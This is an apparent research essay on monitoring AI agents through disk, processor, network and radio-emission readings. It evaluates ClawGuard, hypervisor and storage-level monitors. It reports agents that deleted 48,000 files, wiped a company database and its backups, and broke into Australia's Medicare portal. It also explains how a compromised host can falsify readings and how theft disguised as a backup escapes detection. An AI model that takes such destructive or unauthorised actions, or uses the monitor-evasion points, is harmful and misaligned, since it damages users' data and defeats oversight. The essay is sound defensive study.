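A program of this kind runs on the computer that can reach the files, so that computer's disk and processor counters should change as they do with other ransomware. The number of files may be a poor guide to the load, because AI models often take up several gigabytes each. Encrypting a few of them could move more data than encrypting thousands of documents, depending on how much of each file the program alters. Clark puts the cost of rebuilding one lost model at roughly $75,000 to $500,000.

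### Deletion

A file system records each file's size and where its contents are on the disk. Ordinary deletion removes the file's name from its folder and marks the record and the space as free, but the contents usually stay on the disk until the computer reuses the space. The work of deletion therefore depends mainly on the number of files, and deleting one 50-gigabyte video can cause less disk activity than deleting a thousand short notes. Moving files to a recycle bin takes even less work, because it usually just changes where the file system lists them.

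Secure deletion overwrites the contents first. It should appear as heavy writing with little reading, which makes it easier to measure.

Ordinary deletion should produce a burst of small reads and writes as the file system updates its records. Processor use should also rise, because the operating system has to find each file and check that the program is allowed to delete it. Both expectations are inferences from how file systems work.

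In *SHIELD*, ransomware created and freed file records less often than harmless software did, because most of the samples altered existing files. A classifier trained on these runs might learn to treat freeing many records as a sign of harmless software. It could then rate an agent as more likely to be harmless the more files the agent deleted.

When a computer deletes a file from a solid-state drive, it may send the drive a command called a discard, which identifies the space that no longer holds useful data. Linux counts discarded sectors separately from written ones, so deleting the 10-gigabyte folder could add 10 gigabytes to the discard count while barely changing the write count. But many systems send these commands in a batch about once a week, so the discard count may not rise until days after the deletion.

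### The 48,000 deleted files

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an accident of this kind. A developer had asked an agent to repair some software, which included rebuilding a testing environment. The environment contained Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the developer's live files and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. It also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that the earlier versions stored there were unrecoverable.

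TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* identifies the agent as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the developer counted 48,218 lost files and blamed a clean-up script the agent had written. All three articles depend on the developer's account.

The script deleted about 468 files per second. If a detector had needed ten seconds of readings, nearly 4,700 files would have been deleted before it could raise an alarm. Stopping the script then would still have saved nine-tenths of all the files. With half a second of readings, the loss would have been about 230 files.

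The developer's own computer was the right one to monitor, since a Windows junction can point only to a folder on the same machine. But the counters may not have shown anything unusual. If deleting each file changed 4 kilobytes of records, the deletions would have written about 1.9 megabytes per second, and installing a software update can easily exceed that. Encrypting the same files in the same 103 seconds would have been far more conspicuous. If the files averaged 100 kilobytes, the computer would have read about 47 megabytes per second and written just as much.

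Processor readings might have revealed more than disk readings, but the articles include neither. The agent's assigned task was to clear out an old testing environment, which can also mean deleting thousands of files, so the first seconds of the accident may have looked exactly like the intended job. The number of deletions eventually distinguished the two, but a monitor could have used that number only with a rough estimate of the testing environment's size.

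### Exfiltration

To steal a file, a program only has to read it and send it somewhere. The original stays as it was, so checking for missing or altered files won't reveal the theft. Disk reads and bytes sent should rise together, with few writes. But a recently used file may still be in memory, so reading it may not involve the disk. Compressing the files first would add processor work and reduce the amount sent. These are inferences about what the counters should show.

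The network connection limits how fast data can leave. At 100 megabits per second, sending 10 gigabytes takes more than 13 minutes. A detector that needs ten seconds of readings could in principle stop the transfer after about 125 megabytes had left. In this respect, theft of large amounts of data is easier to interrupt than deletion.

Research on detecting data theft usually relies on more informative data than byte counts. *Machine Learning for Detecting Data Exfiltration* (2020), a review of the field, describes systems that learn to distinguish malicious outgoing network traffic from harmless traffic. Records of that traffic can include destinations and the size and timing of each message. A running total of bytes sent lacks these details, and it rises in the same way whether a company's files are being stolen or backed up to a cloud service.

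Some evidence suggests that processor counters can reveal data theft, but it comes from an attack that works differently from file copying. In *Can Data-Only Exploits be Detected at Runtime Using Hardware Events?*, Torres and Liu studied Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library that let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory. They examined twelve processor events and trained a classifier that separated attacks from regular activity with more than 92% accuracy. This is weak evidence that the same counters would reveal file copying, which uses reading and sending functions as intended, whereas Heartbleed attacks make the library do something it should not do.

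### The Medicare portal

An unauthorised copy can involve little data, as a breach in Australia shows. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) dates the breach to between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's statement that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

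OpenAI wrote in its notice to the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything.

Services Australia's server held the files, so its counters were the most relevant. But program files, settings and file lists are usually small, and a public statistics portal constantly reads data and sends it to the public, so the breach would probably have been hard to distinguish from normal traffic. On this evidence, it was a serious intrusion but hardly a bulk file operation, so we can learn little from it about how well a monitor would detect the theft of a whole archive.

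The data leaving the victim would have shown up on OpenAI's own machines as incoming data, which they also receive whenever an agent looks something up on the web. A rule that raised an alarm when the agent's computer sent out a lot of data would have missed even a much larger theft from the portal.

OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Counts of bytes and disk requests were unlikely to have provided a faster warning.

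### When the damage happens on another machine

An agent's commands often run on one computer while the data is stored on another, and the effect on each computer's counters depends on which one does the work. If an agent on a laptop encrypts documents in a shared network folder, the laptop reads the documents over the network, encrypts them and sends them back. Its processor and network counters should change, but its disk counters may hardly change. If the agent instead tells a database to encrypt its own tables, as JadePuffer did, the laptop sends one instruction and the database server does the rest.

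With cloud services, the damage can happen even farther from the computer running the agent. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database in April 2026. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, the company's head said that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the database and all its volume-level backups with a single request to the cloud provider Railway. The agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* adds that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data and that Railway did not ask for confirmation.

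On the computer running the agent, the deletion would have appeared only as a short network message, much like the many others a coding agent sends. Only Railway could have read the counters on the hardware that held the database. Even those might have shown little, since a provider can delete a volume by changing its own records of who is using which storage. The nine seconds also left almost no time to react. A confirmation step or a separate backup would have protected against this kind of loss better than any reading of the counters.

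A company monitoring its agents this way therefore has to decide which machines to include. It can read the counters on its own file and database servers, which would reveal some of the harm that doesn't show up on an agent's own computer. It usually can't read the counters on a cloud provider's servers or a stranger's. The organisation running the agent may also be different from the one harmed, as in the Medicare breach, and neither would normally have access to the other's readings.

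### Accidents and attacks

A script that deletes 48,000 files by accident does the same work as one an intruder wrote to delete them, but an agent that has made a mistake isn't trying to avoid detection. Such accidents are common enough to matter. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who had looked into a handful of reports of the model GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files. Most often the model had full access to the computer without protective restrictions, tried to set up a temporary directory, and deleted the user's home directory by what Sottiaux called an "honest mistake". Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes how Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which had permission to remove only temporary Office files from a desktop, deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. The owner recovered them from a cloud copy. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted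 Damage* counts 188 cases of agents causing damage without an attacker. Docker and Cyera sell software, including security products, and have an interest in publicizing such cases, but the accidents they describe resemble those that users and OpenAI have reported.

The Medicare breach falls between the two categories. The agent was assigned to research medical spending and got into the portal after failing to obtain data elsewhere. That is more purposeful than deleting the wrong folder, but the available account does not show that the agent tried to conceal its actions.

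Attacks can also involve both people and AI. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a intrusion, investigated by the security company Bitdefender in 2026, in which a criminal affiliated with the 3AM ransomware operation breached a school estate in the UK and then reached other schools. Some of the activity looked like a person at a keyboard, and some looked like a language model reading each result and trying again. In nine retries, the next attempt came after 40 to 101 seconds regardless of the size of the change, while moving to a new task took minutes. Baciu suggests that a person may have chosen the steps while a model handled the retries. The investigators could not examine the attacker's machine, so they could not identify the model or rule out that someone was copying its suggestions by hand.

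This division of labour would make little difference to a monitor on the schools' computers once encryption began, because the attacker used a dedicated encryption program, which puts the same load on a computer whether a person or a model starts it. The readings would not show that AI was involved. Bitdefender based that judgement on the commands and their timing, which a content-blind monitor does not collect.

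The right response to an alarm depends on whether the cause was an accident or an attack. After an accident, it may be enough to pause the agent and ask the user what they intended. After an attack, that may not be enough, because the attacker may still have access to other machines or may come back, as JadePuffer did.

### What the ransomware research covers

The growing evidence for the Trace premise still mostly concerns encryption. *CLEAR*, a public dataset of disk traffic, contains 1,045 tebibytes of data and activity from 137 ransomware variants, and labels each disk command as either ransomware or benign. A detector could learn a great deal about encryption from it, but its labels include no separate category for an agent that deletes a project folder or copies it to another computer. More data with the same two labels would not fill that gap.

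Secure deletion is a partial exception because the San Antonio group recorded it, though as a harmless activity. The argument about ordinary deletion is based mainly on how file systems work, and *SHIELD* provides some discouraging evidence. The argument about exfiltration is based on research into network traffic, most of which uses more information than activity counts provide.

Of the 2026 incidents, the 3AM attack and JadePuffer's second campaign come closest to what ransomware researchers have tested, because both used a dedicated file-encryption program. JadePuffer's first attack, the PocketOS deletion and the Medicare breach affected data on a different machine from the one where the agent's commands started. The 48,000 deleted files were on the same machine as the agent's commands, where a monitor could observe the activity, but the ransomware tests provide little evidence about detecting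 bulk deletion.

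## Where the monitor sits and what it can trust

After choosing which machines to monitor, a company has to decide where the monitor should run. The Integrity premise depends heavily on this decision, because an agent that can switch off the monitor or edit its readings doesn't need to disguise what it does. The drawback of running the monitor farther from the agent's software is that the monitor usually has less detail about what that software is doing.

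### Degrees of separation

A monitor takes readings, stores or sends them, and classifies them. Each step can happen within or outside the reach of the monitored software, so "out-of-band" is a matter of degree. Woralert and colleagues classified their readings on a second computer but took them with a tool on the monitored one. The San Antonio researchers ran all three steps on the host, outside the virtual machine. *Hypervisor-based Double Extortion Ransomware Detection Method Using Kitsune Network Features* (Hirano and Kobayashi, 2025) describes a hypervisor that sends its data to a separate machine through a second network card and hides that card from the monitored Windows system.

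In every arrangement, the monitor's results are reliable only if certain parts of the system work correctly. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor at the boundary of an isolated AI agent, lists these parts, called the trusted computing base, as the isolation layer, the monitor and the host. The design also assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through the channels that the monitor covers.

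The table compares five positions for a monitor.

| Position | What must stay uncompromised | What the monitor can read | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process on the same system | The process, the accounts that control it and the operating system | Usage by each program, file names, commands | Activity that the operating system hides or misreports |
| Kernel | The kernel and the privileged program that loads the monitor | Processes, system calls, file operations, processor events | The agent's instructions and purpose |
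| Hypervisor | The hypervisor and the host | Processor, memory, disk and network activity of the virtual machine | Names of programs and files, unless it reconstructs them |
| Storage device | The drive's controller and its built-in software | Time, type, size and location of each disk request | Programs, processor work, network traffic, reads served from memory |
| Sensor outside the computer | The sensor and the computer that analyses its signal | Combined electrical activity of the hardware | Individual programs, files and operations |

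*On the Generalizability of Machine Learning-based Ransomware Detection in Block Storage* (Reategui, Pletka and Diamantopoulos, 2024) describes one detector with versions for the kernel, the hypervisor and the storage system.

### Inside the operating system

A monitor is easiest to install as an ordinary program on the system it watches, where it can match readings to particular programs. But it then depends on the operating system to supply its readings and keep it running. Garfinkel and Rosenblum explain in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* that intruders with privileged access have many ways to attack such a program. If the monitor crashes, the computer generally keeps running unmonitored.

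A monitor built into the agent is even weaker. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that in many agents modelled on OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, the model, tools and file access share one trust domain. Anything that subverts the agent could therefore also reach the monitor.

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls access to the hardware. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) loads small monitoring programs into the Linux kernel to track which processes an agent starts and which files those processes read and write. In a controlled test, the monitor reconstructed a chain of events that passed from one process to another through a file. The agent's application-level log did not contain this chain. Monitoring slowed the test workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%.

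The monitor collects file and process metadata, so it is not content-blind, but a monitor in the kernel could also collect plain activity counts. Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel and the program that loads the monitor remain trustworthy, and that the agent has not gained kernel-level privileges. Garfinkel and Rosenblum warn that a privileged Linux user may be able to change the kernel by loading a module or writing directly to its memory.

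Kernel readings may be trustworthy enough for monitoring many agents. An agent running under an ordinary user account normally cannot alter the kernel, and an agent that deletes the wrong folder by accident has no reason to try. The readings are much less trustworthy if the agent has administrator rights or finds a way to get them.

### Why a second machine protects only past records

A common precaution is to send the readings to another computer. Woralert and colleagues restrict their counter log to the administrator account, transfer it in segments to a second machine, and then delete the original. Ransomware that takes over the monitored computer cannot encrypt or rewrite the segments already transferred.

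Cryptography can make these records harder to alter. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a log of an agent's actions in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. If *e*ᵢ is entry number *i* and H is the hash function, then

*e*ᵢ.prev = H(*e*ᵢ₋₁)

Each log entry stores a fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone changes entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite entry 51 and every later entry. The system also regularly posts fingerprints of the log to a public blockchain, so outsiders can check a copy without trusting the company that runs the agent. In tests, the system detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, with no false alarms.

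These measures protect stored readings, but they don't ensure that new readings are accurate. Suppose a computer reports its disk activity every second, and an intruder takes full control of it at 14:05. The earlier readings are safe on the second machine. From 14:05, however, the intruder controls the software that produces the readings and can make it report low disk activity while thousands of files are being encrypted. The second machine would then store the false readings unchanged.

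Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot guarantee that entries are true if they were written after an intruder fully compromised the host. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) explains that an attacker who controls the system also has its keys and can add any entry they like.

A remote logging service cannot detect entries that an attacker suppresses before they are sent, according to *Accountability of Things* (2023). Missing performance readings are somewhat easier to notice because readings arrive on a schedule, so a missing one leaves a gap. But a network fault can also cause a gap, and an intruder who sends false readings leaves no gap.

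### The hypervisor

To protect new readings, the monitor has to take them somewhere the agent's software cannot change. Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed the hypervisor for this purpose in 2003. Software in a virtual machine cannot normally alter the hypervisor, but the hypervisor can inspect the machine's processor, memory and devices. It can also pause the virtual machine if the monitor crashes, so the agent doesn't continue unobserved. They assume that a hypervisor is hard to break into, which they consider plausible because hypervisors are much simpler than full operating systems, and some had only about 30,000 lines of code.

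*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) adds that software inside a virtual machine has difficulty detecting this kind of observation, which helps explain why researchers often use it.

The hypervisor can inspect memory pages, registers and disk blocks rather than programs and files. Researchers call this difference the semantic gap. Garfinkel and Rosenblum's prototype bridged it using knowledge of how the monitored operating system arranges its memory. An intruder who changes that arrangement can mislead the monitor, so Garfinkel and Rosenblum treat everything obtained from the monitored system as "tainted".

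Activity counts avoid much of this problem because a hypervisor that handles a virtual machine's disk requests can count them without relying on the machine's own records. The count is hard to falsify, but the semantic gap remains. For example, the hypervisor data used in *Battle for Data Integrity* includes no information about processes or the network.

*RealmEye* (2026) explains that hardware prevents the hypervisor from reading the memory and registers of confidential virtual machines, so inspection methods that rely on a trusted hypervisor don't work on them. The hypervisor might still be able to count the disk and network requests that pass through it, though this is an inference. This matters because the hospitals and law firms that content-blind monitoring might suit also have good reasons to choose confidential machines.

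### The storage device

A monitor inside a drive can keep working even if an intruder controls the whole operating system. In *Learning the Language of NVMe Streams for Ransomware Detection*, Bringoltz, Halperin and colleagues (2025) describe a detector they built at Samsung. It uses the time, size and disk location of each command a computer sends to its drive, and whether the command is a read or a write, but not file contents or entropy.

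These records are more informative than disk totals because they include the location of each read and write. A program that reads a block and soon afterwards writes to the same place may be replacing a file with an encrypted version, while one that writes somewhere else may just be copying the file. The researchers set their detectors to give about one false alarm for every 50 gigabytes of harmless traffic. One version missed 12.5% of the stretches of commands that contained ransomware. In three-quarters of the attack recordings, the ransomware had written no more than about 107 megabytes before the first alarm.

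For a monitor at the storage device, *SHIELD* assumes an intruder who fully controls the operating system but cannot physically reach the monitor or change its built-in software. The intruder can delay or block access to the disk, but cannot make the monitor record file system changes that never happened on the disk. They can also send unnecessary requests or change the timing of real ones, and the monitor would record that activity accurately.

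The version tested in *SHIELD* lacked some of this protection. It sent disk requests through network software on Linux to a separate system, and an intruder who took over that system could have suppressed the records. *SHIELD* leaves building the monitor into a drive's controller to future work.

Drives can also provide some evidence of deletion. *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives* (2025) describes SSD-Insider++, a detector that treats TRIM commands, a form of the discard command described earlier, as possible signs of an attack. The same survey covers RansomTag, which moves detection from the drive to the hypervisor to recover some of the operating system information that the drive lacks. The hypervisor then has to be trustworthy as well.

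### Sensors outside the computer

A sensor beside the monitored computer needs no software on that computer. Even an intruder with full control of the monitored computer's operating system cannot edit the sensor's recordings, as long as the sensor and the computer that analyses its signal are secure.

In *What's Your NIC Whispering?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) placed a probe near a server's network card and classified the electromagnetic emissions it picked up as either normal use of a website or one of seven types of hostile traffic, including flooding and port scanning. The average F1 score across the eight classes was 80.67%. The classes overlapped substantially in signal strength, so strength alone could not separate them. The results show that a card's emissions carry information about its traffic, but the test did not include file theft, so it doesn't show that a probe can detect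 exfiltration.

An outside sensor also cannot stop anything directly. A hypervisor can pause a virtual machine and a drive can refuse writes, but a radio receiver has to alert another system or a person.

### How ClawGuard works

ClawGuard, which Gan and colleagues described in May 2026, applies an outside sensor to AI agents. Two radio receivers sit about two centimetres from a computer and pick up emissions from its processor and memory. These emissions arise because electrical activity changes with the work. The paper approximates the power used by a digital circuit as

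P ≈ α C V² f

where α is how much of the circuit is switching, C is its capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Calculation, memory access and waiting for the network affect these quantities differently, and the receivers record the combined result.

The unit of analysis is a "skill", such as running a database query or compressing logs, which typically takes several seconds. The main dataset contains 12,232 recordings (7.82 terabytes) and covers 16 benign skills and 22 attack skills. An appendix describes the 22 as 21 attacks and one idle state, so the attack count is one too high.

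The system divides each recording into half-second windows that start a quarter of a second apart, and computes 320 features from each window. It corrects for temperature and for differences between collection sessions. A random forest then labels each window as background, normal or attack. The system combines these results to decide whether to flag the recording. Short windows help because an attack may occupy only a small part of a long task.

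In the main test, ClawGuard detected 100% of the 1,650 attack recordings and wrongly flagged 1.16% of the 10,150 normal ones. That is about 118 false alarms, or 7% of all alarms. If attacks made up one recording in a thousand, instead of 14%, the same rates would produce about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

Classifying a recording takes a median of 18 milliseconds once the features are ready, but the radios have to record the activity first. If the system waited for a full 20-second recording, an agent deleting files at the rate of the 48,000-file accident could remove more than 9,000 before any alarm.

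### Problems with the main result

The researchers collected recordings in cycles, and their stated default is to train on all cycles but one and test on the remaining cycle. This is stricter than a random split because recordings from the same cycle have similar temperatures and background radio noise. For the main result, however, they mention only a "production split" and give the number of recordings of each kind. They don't explain which recordings they used for training or how they chose the alarm threshold. They may have used the default split, but the description is too brief to confirm this.

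The details matter because conditions drifted so much. In a set of 1,529 recordings of benign skills, the features carried about 18 times as much information about the collection cycle as about the skill. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising when a recording was made. In one of the researchers' checks, a simple classifier trained on benign and attack recordings from separate collections reached 99.3% accuracy but missed all 11 attacks.

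The original frequencies were also a problem. The researchers had tuned one receiver to 1.8 GHz, expecting it to pick up processor activity, and the other to 105 MHz for memory. They later surveyed frequencies from 1 to 3,000 MHz while the computer was idle, calculating or using memory heavily. The main classifier relied heavily on the 1.8 GHz signal, but the survey showed that this signal partly reflected the governor, the software that raises and lowers the processor's clock speed. With the clock speed fixed, idle and busy periods looked much more alike at that frequency.

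This also weakens the claim to independence from the computer's software, because the governor is part of that software. Gan and colleagues note that an intruder with full control could change the governor's settings. The receiver would still record the emissions accurately, but the intruder would have influenced them.

The researchers then chose 80 MHz for the processor and 800 MHz for memory, and made new recordings over 98 minutes. On these frequencies ClawGuard detected 90.3% of attack recordings but correctly identified only 70% of background recordings, for an overall accuracy of 88.3%. In three of the ten cycles it labelled every background window as an attack. The new recordings covered the 14 attack classes that remained after filtering, along with idle time, but none of the 16 benign skills. They therefore provide no evidence that ClawGuard can tell an attack from an agent's ordinary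 work, even on the better-chosen frequencies.

Performance on other tasks varied widely:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Identifying one of 3 benign skills | Average F1 score of 0.894 |
| Identifying one of 16 benign skills | Average F1 score of 0.146 |
| Identifying one of 22 attack skills on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer | Average F1 score of 0.082, close to chance |
| Training on one Raspberry Pi run and testing on another | Average F1 score of 0 |

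The Raspberry Pi tests used only 155 recordings, so they are weak evidence about what a larger dataset could achieve. They do show that a model trained on one session may be useless in the next. Methods that learn only normal activity and flag anything unusual also performed close to chance on the researchers' data.

In one small experiment, the researchers induced the agent to run a file-deletion skill in 30 tasks. A classifier using whole 20-second recordings detected 55% of these attacks. The paper reports that using short windows raised this to 83%, but it gives identical figures for a test on the full set of attack skills, so it is unclear whether the improvement applies to deletion alone. The paper does not report how many files the agent deleted.

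### The intended plan

ClawGuard's full design is not meant to judge an agent from readings alone. It also needs the sequence of skills that the agent is supposed to perform, delivered through a secure channel outside the monitored computer. If *W* is the planned sequence and *Ŵ* is the sequence inferred from the emissions, the system raises an alarm when

D(*W*, *Ŵ*) > δ

where D measures how many changes it takes to turn one sequence into the other, and δ is the threshold. Suppose the plan is to open a file, summarise it, write an email and send it. If the monitor infers an extra shell command between the summary and the email, the sequences differ by one insertion.

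Gan and colleagues did not evaluate this comparison at scale. They tested only parts of the full system, namely whether the radios could identify some skills and whether a classifier could recognise attacks. They used event records from the agent's software to find where the relevant activity began and ended. A deployed system would have to get this timing from the trusted plan, since the software might be compromised.

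The researchers describe their work on ClawGuard as a feasibility study on a single device. They acknowledge that the system does not transfer well between computers or days without recalibration, and that detecting an attack with the same emissions as an authorised skill remains an open problem. The study is good evidence that an outside sensor can collect information about an agent's work, but much weaker evidence that the system can use this information to detect attacks reliably.

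### When authentic readings look ordinary

Some harm would be undetectable even if the readings were perfectly protected. Suppose an agent copies a company's files to cloud storage every night, as its user requested. One night it uses the same program to send the same files to an account controlled by a thief. Criminals already steal files with legitimate tools. Hirano and Kobayashi describe a leaked manual that instructs partners of the Conti ransomware group to use rclone, a program for managing cloud storage.

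Even if the hypervisor is secure and every reading is genuine, the monitor cannot distinguish a theft from a backup when the computer reads the same data, does the same processing and sends the same number of bytes in both cases. The distance d(P, Q) between the distribution of readings during the theft, P, and during the backup, Q, is then zero. Gan and colleagues' condition for telling two activities apart requires this distance to exceed drift and noise, so it cannot be met even with a noiseless sensor. Moving the monitor farther from the agent protects the readings from tampering but does not make the two activities easier to distinguish.

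A monitor with access to network metadata might notice an unfamiliar address, though two accounts with the same storage provider may share an address. Hirano and Kobayashi's detector groups packet statistics by source and destination. Adding these statistics improved its average F score for the exfiltration phase by 0.166, but it required collecting all network traffic, which is much more intrusive than counting bytes.

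ClawGuard's plan comparison might not help either, because the plan includes a backup and the radios would pick up what looks like one. Gan and colleagues count changing a skill's parameters, such as where it sends files, as hijacking, but their monitor can detect the change only if it alters the computer's physical activity.

Encryption poses the same problem. An agent that encrypts an archive and saves the key does almost exactly the same work as one that discards the key, because an AES-256 key is only 32 bytes long.

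## Why laboratory accuracy falls on other machines and workloads

No processor event records who holds an encryption key or whether the files' owner agreed to the encryption. *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware* (Zhou, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) used this as an argument against detecting malware with counters.

The argument holds for authorisation, but a detector could still be useful. Ransomware may differ from most legitimate encryption in practice, for instance by working through thousands of files without a pause. A detector that uses this difference relies on a correlation found on one set of programs and machines, which can disappear on another. If a company starts encrypting its whole archive every night, fast encryption of many files no longer indicates an attack there. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier studies for treating such correlations as causes without explaining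 why the chosen events should indicate malice.

### The Boston University experiment

Researchers at Boston University collected 962 malicious programs from 35 families and 962 harmless ones. They ran each program 32 times on physical computers with AMD processors and Windows 7, which gave 61,568 recordings of six processor events. They summarised each recording in 192 numbers and reduced these to 12.

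One study avoided virtual machines because counter readings differ there. In a side experiment, it ran two standard test programs on an Intel computer, first directly and then inside a virtual machine. Most correlations between the two settings were low, which suggests that a detector trained on physical computers may need retraining for virtual ones. No event gave identical readings in both settings, but this is weaker evidence because counts vary somewhat from run to run anyway.

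Zhou and colleagues were mainly concerned with how earlier studies had divided recordings into training and test data. A split by recording puts a random tenth of all recordings in the test set. Each program has 32 recordings, so on average about 29 of them go into the training data, and nearly every test recording comes from a program the classifier has already seen. Zhou and colleagues remark that machine learning is then unnecessary, because a hash of each file would identify the program perfectly. A split by program puts all 32 of a program's recordings in the same set, so every program in the test set is new to the classifier.

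Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters*, a later and shorter account of the experiment, give these F1 scores:

| Classifier | Split by recording | Split by program |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.84% | 81.29% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.59% | 80.22% |
| Decision tree | 83.39% | 80.22% |
| Neural network | 78.75% | 35.66% |
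| AdaBoost | 75.01% | 70.32% |
| Naive Bayes | 14.32% | 9.90% |

Most scores fell by only three to five percentage points, but the neural network did far worse, detecting 22% of the malware among new programs. These figures appear to come from a single division of the data. The researchers also repeated ten-fold cross-validation 1,000 times, and the averages hardly depended on whether the data were split by recording or by program. The random forest averaged 83.75% by recording and 83.61% by program, and the neural network averaged 74% and 73.69%. AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules, did slightly better on new programs. Results varied more when the data were split by program. For the random forest, the standard deviation rose from 1.3 to 2.3 points.

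The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that counters have limited accuracy on general malware than that accuracy collapses on new programs. Even on programs it had already seen, the best classifier scored about 85%, well below the 97% or more that several ransomware studies reported with far fewer programs. The test conditions may also have helped the classifiers, because the harmless programs had internet access and, if they opened a window, received random keystrokes and mouse clicks, while the malware had neither. Zhou and colleagues argue that network access did not affect the results, because both groups of programs functioned properly.

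*On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues, 2026), first presented at a 2024 conference, reports similar scores from a later experiment with 3,700 malicious and 3,700 harmless samples. One neural network reached 82.3% accuracy with 16 processor events, 79.0% with four and 76.6% with two. The results for two and four events are more relevant to live monitoring because a processor can count only a few events at once. The researchers split their data at random and don't mention keeping recordings of the same program together.

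### How a 20% rate became 264 files

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the cost of false alarms with a standard Windows 7 installation, which has 1,323 executable files. They take a false discovery rate of 20% from an earlier study by another team, whose median precision across malware families was about 80%. They then multiply:

0.20 × 1,323 ≈ 264

and conclude that a detector with this rate would wrongly flag 264 Windows files. The conclusion of the 2021 paper repeats the calculation with a rate of 15% and arrives at 198.

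This calculation is wrong, because a false discovery rate is a share of alarms, not of harmless files. On a clean Windows installation every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate is 100% whether the detector flags one file or a thousand. The number of flagged files depends on the false positive rate. Because the Boston experiment used equal numbers of malicious and harmless programs, the published figures are enough to work it out:

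false positive rate = true positive rate × (1 − precision) / precision

For the random forest, split by program, the true positive rate was 78.44% and the precision 84.36%:

0.7844 × 0.1564 / 0.8436 ≈ 0.145

A false positive rate of 14.5% would be about 192 of the 1,323 files. This is close to 198 only because the forest's precision and true positive rate happened to be similar. For the neural network, the mistaken method gives 115 files instead of the correct 28.

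Even the corrected figures are rough, because the detector judges running programs and many Windows files rarely run. But the practical objection still applies, because a detector that flags one harmless program in seven would be intolerable on an office computer.

### Different meanings of "malware"

Botacin and Grégio argue in *Why we need a theory of maliciousness* that studies of counters reach opposite conclusions partly because researchers mean different things by malware. Most malware works through ordinary software functions, such as opening and changing files, and affects the processor only incidentally. Some malware abuses the hardware itself. A Rowhammer attack, for example, accesses memory so intensively that it changes bits in neighbouring cells. It may also flush the processor's cache unusually often, which a counter can record.

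To test this explanation, Botacin and Grégio compared two random forests on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless Linux programs. One used counter readings, and the other used records of the functions each program called. Fifty of the malicious programs exploited hardware effects.

| Evidence used | Accuracy on ordinary malware | Accuracy on malware exploiting hardware effects | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
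| Function calls | 98% | 6% | 93.4% |
| Counters | 85% | 96% | 85.55% |
| Both | 98% | 96% | 97.9% |

Overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of malware. Hardware exploits made up 5% of the malicious programs, so the overall accuracy of counters was 0.95 × 85 + 0.05 × 96, or 85.55%. If both kinds had been equally common, with the same accuracy on each, counters would have scored 90.5% and function calls 52%, reversing the ranking.

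The figures for hardware exploits come from just 50 programs. In a second test, the researchers created altered copies to obtain 500 programs of each kind. Counters still did better than the function-call detector on hardware exploits, but their lead shrank from 90 percentage points to 17. The function-call detector may have done so badly in the first test partly because it had few hardware exploits to learn from.

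This supports the view that general malware and ransomware are different targets, but it doesn't show that ransomware is easy to detect. Botacin and Grégio class ransomware with ordinary malware, on which counters reached only 85% and didn't improve detection when added to function calls. But they argue that one program escaping a detector doesn't make the method worthless, since antivirus companies still use signatures of known malware even though attackers can evade them.

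Ransomware should also be considered separately because most of it has to process many files, while general malware includes programs that steal a password or wait for instructions, which may take little measurable work. Aboelmagd and colleagues found many more branch and cache misses in WannaCry than in a harmless program, and attributed them to WannaCry's repeated encryption. A score of about 80% across 35 malware families is therefore a poor estimate of how well counters detect bulk encryption.

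Companies have also adopted the method. *Hardware-based Malware Detectors Actually Work* (2022), co-written at KAUST, describes how Intel uses counters in its Threat Detection Technology, which Microsoft Defender for Endpoint uses. Botacin and Grégio write that Intel's purpose was to tackle ransomware. Adoption suggests that the companies find the readings useful, but it doesn't show how often the readings alone would raise a false alarm.

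### Other file systems and databases

Limiting detection to ransomware does not solve the problem of unfamiliar machines. Reategui and colleagues, at IBM and the Swiss university EPFL, studied this problem with detectors that analyse disk requests. They started with features that Hirano and Kobayashi had developed, including the average entropy of the data, the amount read and written, and the spread of disk locations.

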